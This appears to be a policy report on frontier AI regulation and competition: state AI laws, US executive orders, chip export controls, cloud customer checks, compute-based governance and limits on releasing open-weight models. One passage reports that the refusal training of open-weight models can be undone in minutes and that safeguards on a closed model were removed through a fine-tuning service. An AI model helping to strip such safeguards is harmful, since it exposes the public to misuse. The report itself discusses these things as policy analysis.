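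California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. A developer with a model above the law's compute threshold and more than $500 million in revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. A smaller developer with a model above the threshold must publish only basic information about it. Both must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require outside testing and gives no official the power to stop a release. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its revenue.

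New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

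SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was much stricter than its successor. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It would also have needed a yearly outside audit, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 was not a licensing law, because the developer itself would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable and defended that judgment in court. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when a smaller, specialized one could be just as dangerous. Its successor kept the focus on large models.

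### Which developers the laws cover

The largest closed-model laboratories have the most obligations under each of these laws because they exceed the compute and revenue thresholds and sell in all three jurisdictions. In Europe, a start-up that trains a much smaller model has less paperwork if it publishes the weights under a free licence than if it keeps them closed. This runs against the charge that containment favours closed developers over open ones, although the exemption covers only some documents.

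Some of the cheap open-weight models that most worried the closed laboratories fell below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's higher threshold and a thirtieth of California's. More open-weight models will cross these thresholds as their developers train larger ones, although the Commission can raise the European threshold.

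In California, a start-up that uses investors' money to train a frontier model before it has much revenue would have to publish basic information and report incidents. It would not face the full requirements until its revenue passed $500 million. Europe has no such revenue threshold, so the start-up would have to meet the same requirements there as Google.

Large open-weight developers get no special treatment above the thresholds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the European threshold but well under half of California's. Meta can afford the tests, but the duty to keep reducing risks after release is harder for an open-weight developer to meet, because other people have copies that it cannot change.

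Most people who work with open-weight models fine-tune existing ones, training them further on their own data, and never train one from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner takes on a model provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the largest Llama 3.1 model on 100 million tokens of medical text. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens, so the hospital would need about 52,000 times as much text to reach a third. It therefore does not become a model provider, though it may still have duties under the EU's separate rules for medical AI.

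California's law is less clear about fine-tuning. It counts the computation used in the original training and any later fine-tuning together, so someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10²⁶ operations could arguably count as a frontier developer after adding almost no computation. A small firm in this position would face only the lighter duties, but it would need legal advice to know whether they applied. Under the earlier bill, SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible unless the fine-tuner used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. This protected smaller fine-tuners, but a company that gave away a model could remain responsible for other people's changes to it. A closed laboratory would have faced less of that risk because it can control who fine-tunes its model and how.

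Overall, these laws offer weak support for the claim that safety rules shut out open-source rivals. They impose most of their requirements on the companies that critics expect to benefit. The European law is the most likely to reach smaller competitors, because its compute threshold is ten times lower and it has no revenue threshold.

### Voluntary federal testing

The US government came close to requiring tests in May 2026. According to The Next Web, a draft executive order would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but put it off. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump changed his mind after calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser.

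The executive order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order also rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

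The test measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the threshold is secret. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized this arrangement because no outside expert can catch mistakes. It also noted that the order has no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get a model early. Although the program is voluntary, it can affect competition because trusted partners can use a powerful new model to find holes in their own software before their rivals have access. Companies that are not chosen cannot tell what they would have to do to qualify.

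CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed.

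The testers' independence is also in doubt. Staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the president's staff gain more influence over decisions about models, political connections become more useful to the companies that have them.

By early December 2026 Congress had not required frontier developers to obtain licenses or undergo testing. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank.

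### Amodei's outline and Sacks's reply

Amodei's proposal would replace voluntary testing with law. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
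4. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. An agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block internal training as well as public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Existing laws in California and New York include no such power, and the European Commission's power to withdraw a model applies to models on the market. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and he opposes a general pause in AI development. He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm even when they comply, a position that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supported.

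At about the same time, Suleyman told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people, but they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Three and a half years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

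Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when a company has a single family of models. He argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

The familiar argument about fixed costs extends to custom models, since a firm that makes a hundred models for a hundred clients might need a hundred tests. If the rules covered such models, they would push businesses toward the large laboratories' standard products.

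Whether licensing and testing rules would cover firms that adapt small models depends on the definition of a frontier model. Amodei's testing rule is for "frontier AI models" and his evaluators would go to "frontier AI companies," terms that do not seem to include a firm that adapts a small model for an insurer. In October, Sacks criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which he warned would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier.

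A rough calculation supports Sacks's worry about a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. Raising the threshold or adding a revenue limit would answer most of his objection, but it would also leave more models untested, and safety advocates point out that small downloadable models also carry risks.

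The fixed-cost argument does not apply to the waiting period. The rule would delay whichever company had just built a much more capable model, while companies behind it could keep catching up. As one of the leading laboratories, Anthropic would be among the first to wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

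### Is the power to block training a licence?

US drug law contains both kinds of control. A company that wants to try a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration and can begin the trial after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's explicit approval.

Amodei's proposed general power to block a dangerous model looks more like the rule for trials. A developer could go ahead unless the government found an unacceptable risk and stepped in. It would not need a licence, though it might well ask for permission first if it expected an objection.

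His fifth principle is closer to the rule for selling drugs. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer could continue only if safety had improved enough. An agency would judge whether it had, so the developer would in practice need its approval. Parekh reached a similar conclusion, calling the combined testing and blocking powers "something close to a license to train." A bill could make the rule less like a license by setting a deadline after which the developer may proceed, or more like one by forbidding any training until the agency has finished its review.

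The agency would also have wide discretion. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but doubts that it can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of assessing AI risk is immature. Large companies have the staff and data to argue over these calls, and a newcomer may not. That makes the fifth principle more open to capture than anything now in force in California or New York.

Congress could forbid an AI licensing agency from considering how many laboratories the market needs. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, could reject a new airline if it decided the public did not need another one. Under such a rule, an agency that had let Anthropic train a model would have to give a safety reason for stopping a rival from training a similar one. If the rival planned to publish its model's weights, the agency would have such a reason, because nobody could recall the model afterward.

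## Control of chips and cloud computing

To block a dangerous training run, an agency must first know that someone is planning one. It can learn little from code and data, because a developer can keep copies of both anywhere, but chips are harder to hide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, with power and cooling to match, and few companies can supply them. Suleyman's second proposal would make use of developers' dependence on these suppliers. But several of the suppliers also develop AI models, so a rule enforced through them could give them power over their competitors.

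### From the lithography machine to the model

Most leading AI chips depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the chips and sells them, largely to cloud companies, which install them in data centers and rent them to developers. A government can step in at each stage:

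| Stage | Leading firms | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Refuse to let the machines leave the country |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Forbid production for certain customers |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Require a licence or a safety promise for each sale |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Make the provider check its customers |
| Model development | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Set conditions on large training runs |

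Controls early in the chip supply chain involve very few companies, but they restrict other uses of chips as well as AI. A country without lithography machines, for example, cannot make advanced chips for its hospitals. A condition on training runs can target a single project, but only if someone finds it.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest case for governing AI through the chip supply chain. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent, because regulators can detect large data centers, deny people chips and count the operations those chips perform. They estimated that AI chips for data centers made up only about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to them would not affect ordinary computers. Five of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI. Such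 rules would have covered the company and might also have helped it.

The paper concedes that hardware controls work best against the few frontier models, because some dangerous specialized models need little computing power.

### Who owns the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", or multiples of the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Google held about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that share came from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes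 smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent AI chips from other companies, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer with enough money can therefore find computing capacity to rent, but will often have to rent it from a company that has its own AI laboratory.

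No American law required permission to buy chips at home, so containment rules did not create this concentration. Spending explains more of it: the four largest cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Export controls may have raised the American share a little by keeping Chinese buyers out of the market.

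### A safety promise from every Nvidia customer

In September 2023 Suleyman told the Financial Times that Nvidia's chips were "an incredibly practical chokepoint" through which the United States could impose itself on everyone else in AI. He wanted Washington to require buyers of the chips to accept at least the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House that July, and probably more. Gordon reported that the companies had promised to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to reveal AI-generated content. Suleyman said the odds of Congress passing AI legislation were "very low."

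The seven companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Suleyman's own Inflection. The minimum version of his rule would have added no costs for them, but a competitor that had made no commitments would have had to start paying for tests. The commitments did not forbid open release, and Meta made them in the same week that it published the weights of Llama 2. The threat to open-weight developers came from the "more than that", which Suleyman did not specify.

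A rule limited to Nvidia's customers would also have treated large companies unequally. It would not have covered Google's own chips, which by Epoch AI's figures account for nearly a fifth of all AI computing power sold since 2022, but a start-up with a single rack of Nvidia chips would have had to sign the promise. The proposal left open whether a company that rents chips counts as a customer. Excluding renters would let most developers avoid the rule by renting, while including them would require cloud companies to collect promises from thousands of small clients.

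Enforcement would be awkward too. After a sale, the seller can punish a buyer who breaks a promise only by refusing the next order. Sastry and colleagues discussed a stronger method, in which each chip carries a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slows down or stops if the licence expires. They warned that hackers or an abusive government could exploit this mechanism, and would consider it only where the expected harm was extremely high. Such licences would also take away one of the main attractions of open-weight models, because a start-up that runs a model on its own server to avoid relying on a supplier would then rely on whoever renewed the licences for its chips.

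### Export controls

Export controls, which the Commerce Department enforces, are the only one of the three main instruments that the United States has used at scale. A company that wants to sell advanced chips to a restricted customer must apply for a licence, and in doing so it discloses its foreign orders to officials but not to competitors. The rules mainly exclude Chinese buyers.

The government keeps having to extend the rules. On May 31, 2026, the department confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are located. An 18-month gap in enforcement may have let them buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without one, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), although Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed. In November the department tightened the rules for sales to third-party data centers abroad and required licences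 for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Congressional leaders have since agreed to put three export bills into the annual defense bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

American start-ups do not need an export licence to buy chips at home, so export controls do little to protect Microsoft or OpenAI from domestic competitors. The controls may also help small American buyers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies.

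The controls restrain Chinese laboratories, several of which publish their models' weights. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, has called for tighter limits on those laboratories' access to computing power. It argues that the limits would help democracies lead in AI, and they would also weaken some of its cheapest competitors. American developers of open-weight models would also benefit, while American businesses that only download models would have fewer good ones to choose from.

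### Customer checks and the gatekeeper problem

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one. To address this gap, customer checks would require cloud companies to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, much as banks must verify who opens an account, and to report suspicious cases to the government. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for such checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, which Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost at least $100 million. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

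A weaker version, the Cloud Security Act, came before Congress in June 2026 and would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, said China must not dodge export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy," according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

Checks of this kind would have Google, Microsoft and Amazon examine customers on the government's behalf, including customers that compete with their own AI laboratories. Critics object that the companies could use the checks to study a competitor's plans or delay its work. Google already rents computing power to Anthropic while selling Gemini models that compete with Anthropic's.

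How serious this is depends on what information the check requires. Suppose a start-up wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for a rented chip, it needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. To supply them, the cloud company must know the number of chips, the dates and how to connect the machines. Sastry and colleagues proposed basing checks on the same information. The provider would then learn little new, except sometimes the customer's identity.

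The objection is much stronger against the paper's further idea that a developer should submit safety audit results before renting large amounts of computing power. A competitor could use those results to learn what an unreleased model can do. The provider could also cut off a customer it suspected of breaking the rules, and a start-up might run out of money before it could prove it had followed them.

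Sastry and colleagues had the opposite worry, that a cloud company may approve too many customers because it earns money from each one. They proposed that a regulator set the conditions and the cloud company only carry them out. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on the customer. Google would lose a great deal of revenue by turning away Anthropic, but little by turning away a small laboratory that planned to give away a rival to Gemini. Letting providers choose whom to serve is therefore riskier for the small laboratory.

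Developers that own their chips would escape the check because they have no cloud provider to examine them. These include Google and SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI and its data centers. Biden's order dealt with this by also requiring companies to report large clusters they owned. Without that requirement, customer checks would burden laboratories that rent computing power but not the richest ones, which build their own clusters. The checks would also be harder for small cloud companies, since the staff and systems needed are largely a fixed cost. Some might stop accepting large AI customers, who would then have to go to Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

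Hardly any of this would affect people who only run or fine-tune open-weight models, as long as the threshold stayed high. Sastry and colleagues recommended reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

### Conditions on large training runs

Governments could also regulate how developers use their chips, regardless of how they got them. The mildest rule would require developers to report large training runs, as Biden's executive order did, so that the government knows what they plan to do.

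The most drastic condition in the Sastry paper is multiparty control. Modified chips would start a large job only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. The parties might be a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body. The paper compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorized person to open. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

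Under multiparty control, the people voting on a planned run would need to know a good deal about it, including trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that the arrangement could spread power, by stopping one reckless developer from acting alone, or concentrate it among those who held a veto. They did not propose giving votes to competing laboratories, but a regulator short of expertise might well borrow staff or advice from those laboratories. A newcomer would then need approval from people connected to its rivals.

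Sastry and colleagues warned that control of computing power could "prop up the powerful" and that companies might try to capture the regulators. They recommended public consultation, appeals to the courts, protection for whistleblowers and an exemption for small-scale computing. These safeguards would make abuse harder to hide but would not change who owns the chips, and ownership has become more concentrated since the paper appeared.

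### The diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. Most other countries faced a cap equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips each, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. A cloud company that met strict security standards could get a general authorization to build data centers abroad, but it could place no more than 7% of its computing power in any one capped country.

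The rule was less strict on open-weight models than on closed ones. It required a licence to send the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to much of the world, but it exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. Meta could therefore have published a model for anyone to download, while OpenAI might have needed a licence to place a comparable one in a foreign data centre. These exemptions make it less likely that the rule was meant to protect closed laboratories from open competition.

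In the cloud market, however, the rule favored large companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could afford to meet the security standards and could apply for the general authorization, while a local provider in India or Poland would have had to compete for part of its country's quota.

Microsoft first said it was confident it could comply with the rule, but in February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, urged Trump to drop the caps for friendly countries and keep the security standards. That would have removed the limit on Microsoft's own sales and kept the requirement that smaller providers would find hardest to meet. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule outright. Anthropic supported it and asked the government to lower the number of chips that buyers in the capped countries could get without a licence. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply.

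The GAIN AI Act split the companies differently. The bill would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before shipping advanced chips to China or other embargoed countries. American buyers would have had 15 days to take up an order first, according to Particle News' *Microsoft and Amazon line up behind GAIN AI Act*. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the bill and Nvidia opposed it. Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that it supported the bill, according to Reuters.

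The bill would have put the cloud companies ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips, and a clause for "trusted entities" would have let selected companies send chips to their foreign data centers without individual licences, as investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) explains. Nvidia, which stood to lose customers, argued that the bill would restrict global competition and leave other countries short of computing power. Google took no position. It makes most of its own chips, so it had less to gain from priority access to Nvidia's.

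The GAIN AI Act covered even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls and that posed no threat to national security, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. A measure against dangerous AI would hardly need to reserve those chips for American buyers, so the bill's critics had a point about its purpose. David Sacks urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

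The dispute is good evidence that cloud companies will support a chip restriction that serves them, but weak evidence of a campaign against open-source rivals, because any American company, including an open-weight developer, could have used the right to buy first. Nvidia's interest has been consistent. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the export provisions in the new defense bill.

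### Do the chokepoints hold?

Export controls did not stop Chinese laboratories from building strong open-weight models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first controls in 2022. The US government banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released the model.

The controls have been more successful at limiting scale. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it held. They put its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is roughly 7% of the capacity of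 the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They attributed Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to export controls.

Seven percent is still enough to train a powerful model. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Horinger can perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 36 days. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take a little over a day. Training on Huawei chips would probably be slower in practice, and the site has other customers. Colossus 2 could finish the 10²⁶-operation run in under three days, which leaves its owner far more computing capacity for experiments and bigger models.

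Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that they will be renting the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of the Horinger data center, so renting weakens the controls much more than any one Chinese data center does.

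Huawei's factories cannot yet fill the gap. Somala and Bye expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). One of the main constraints is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Shilov reported that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand in China (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

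DeepSeek is nonetheless moving to Huawei's chips. On December 1, 2026, it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the chips already handled large volumes of customer traffic. The model began to answer within 277 milliseconds in half of cases, even though requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). That is fast enough for a commercial service, but training a model is harder than running one. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, but they expected it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

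Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. China's best models trail the American frontier by several months or more, according to Brookings. Chip controls are probably one reason for the gap, along with China's smaller spending. Chinese laboratories can narrow it without more chips, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

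### What leaks mean for competition

Chip controls can protect a company's market or make people safer only if they work at least partly. In practice, they restrict the most advanced models but are less effective against weaker ones. A closed laboratory may gain several months in which no Chinese open-weight model can match its best one. It gains much less from customers who are content with last year's capabilities, because they can download a Chinese model and run it on a few rented chips.

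A chip shortage also limits a Chinese company's ability to sell AI services more than its ability to publish model weights. To serve customers around the world, DeepSeek would need enough chips for all of them, but people who download its models supply their own. Export controls may therefore give Chinese laboratories another reason to release their weights, which closed American laboratories would not want.

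The controls have come close to entrenching Huawei as a competitor to Nvidia. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying chips to China would give it more reason to build a separate supply chain. Huawei now has Chinese customers who cannot freely buy better American chips, and DeepSeek's engineers are helping to write the software that makes Huawei's chips useful.

Some organizations can get around chip export controls more easily than others. A large Chinese company can pay for a data center in another country, while a university or small company in a country where chip purchases newly require licences may have to wait for approval.

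A condition on training runs inside the United States would probably be harder to evade than an export control, because American officials can inspect a data center in Tennessee but have to rely on satellite images of one in Inner Mongolia. The rule would bind American open-weight developers but not Chinese ones, so American closed laboratories would lose some of their domestic open-weight rivals but still compete with foreign ones.

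## Limits on releasing model weights

Chip controls apply before a developer trains a model. Once the model exists, a government that wants to limit its spread has to regulate its release. It has far more power over a closed model than over an open-weight one, because a developer can switch off a closed model but not copies that people have already downloaded. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

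### What a developer gives up by publishing

An open-weight developer also gets no record of what people do with their copies of the model. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

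Suleyman and Wiblin disagreed in 2023 about how hard it is to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that undoing it can take only minutes. It also takes very little computing power, far below the threshold at which European rules treat a fine-tuner as a model provider. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken the safeguards while fine-tuning a model for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

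Closed models share this weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed an OpenAI model's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI can screen that service's customers or shut it down, while Meta has no such control over people who have already downloaded Llama.

For many users, the developer's loss of control is an advantage. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's shutdown and cited the episode as proof that customers could not rely on American models. The Next Web reported that Zhipu's shares rose 33%. Governments also lose control of open-weight models. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a paper on biological risks, notes that China runs the world's most sophisticated internet censorship and is also the leading distributor of models that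 get around it.

### From a warning to a ban

Officials and lawmakers have tried or proposed limits that range from publishing a warning to banning open release. This table lists them from mildest to strictest.

| Limit | What an open-weight developer must do | Does a closed rival bear the same burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | Nothing, though it may lose cautious customers | Yes, if officials assess closed models as well |
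| Testing before release | Pay for tests and perhaps wait for the result | The cost is similar, but a closed model may pass more easily |
| Liability for distributors | Convince websites and cloud companies that carrying the model is safe for them | Much less, because it runs its own service |
| Restriction on distillation | Show that it did not train on a rival's outputs without permission | In law yes, but a leading laboratory has little reason to copy others |
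| Ban by country of origin | Leave the market, or stop building on banned models | Only if it comes from the same country |
| General ban | Keep its weights private | No |

A warning does not stop anyone from publishing or downloading model weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering its Kimi K3 model as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In the meantime, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model and released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder, they found that K3 was far behind the leading US models at cyberattacks but ahead of other open-weight models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

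Customers may react to a warning even though it forbids nothing, much as websites seem to have favored Google when they feared fines under the GDPR. Such a warning is fair to open-weight developers if officials test closed models the same way. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would be more selective, promoting American open-weight models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

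Neutral testing is hard to design, because a single test for everyone can favor closed laboratories. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, and either model could help with a cyberattack if it had no safeguards. The closed laboratory can ask testers to judge its whole service, including the filters that block requests and the staff who ban suspicious accounts. Careful testers would examine the open-weight model without safeguards, because anyone who downloads it can delete them. The closed model could therefore pass while the open one fails, and that result would reflect a real difference in danger.

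According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act makes some allowance for the fact that open-weight developers can hardly monitor misuse. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that build on the model. Özcan and colleagues would go further and make the degree of openness depend on evidence of safety, so that developers could publish an advanced model only after showing that they can control the risks.

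Another approach makes distributors responsible for enforcement. Tech Policy Press published a proposal to outlaw open-weight models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the government named the forbidden models, distributors could delete them. Making distributors liable for any harm a model caused would be much more restrictive. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025, so checking them at $50 each would cost over $100 million. The company would probably remove models from developers it did not know. Google and Microsoft would have to decide whether to carry models that compete with their own.

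Lawmakers can also make the original developer liable for what others do with its model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists California, New York and Massachusetts among the states that have tried to create or expand such liability. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, these laws would burden open-weight developers more than closed ones, because open-weight developers would have to insure against what strangers do with their models. No court has yet decided whether publishing a model that later enables a large attack counts as negligence, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026).

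### The dispute over distillation

A company that distills a stronger model sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the Senate banking committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known operation of this kind against it. US officials then claimed that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called distillation theft and threatened sanctions. Mike Masnick doubted the claim about K3 in a July article for the technology blog he founded, Techdirt (2026), because Fable 5 had been available only briefly and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time.

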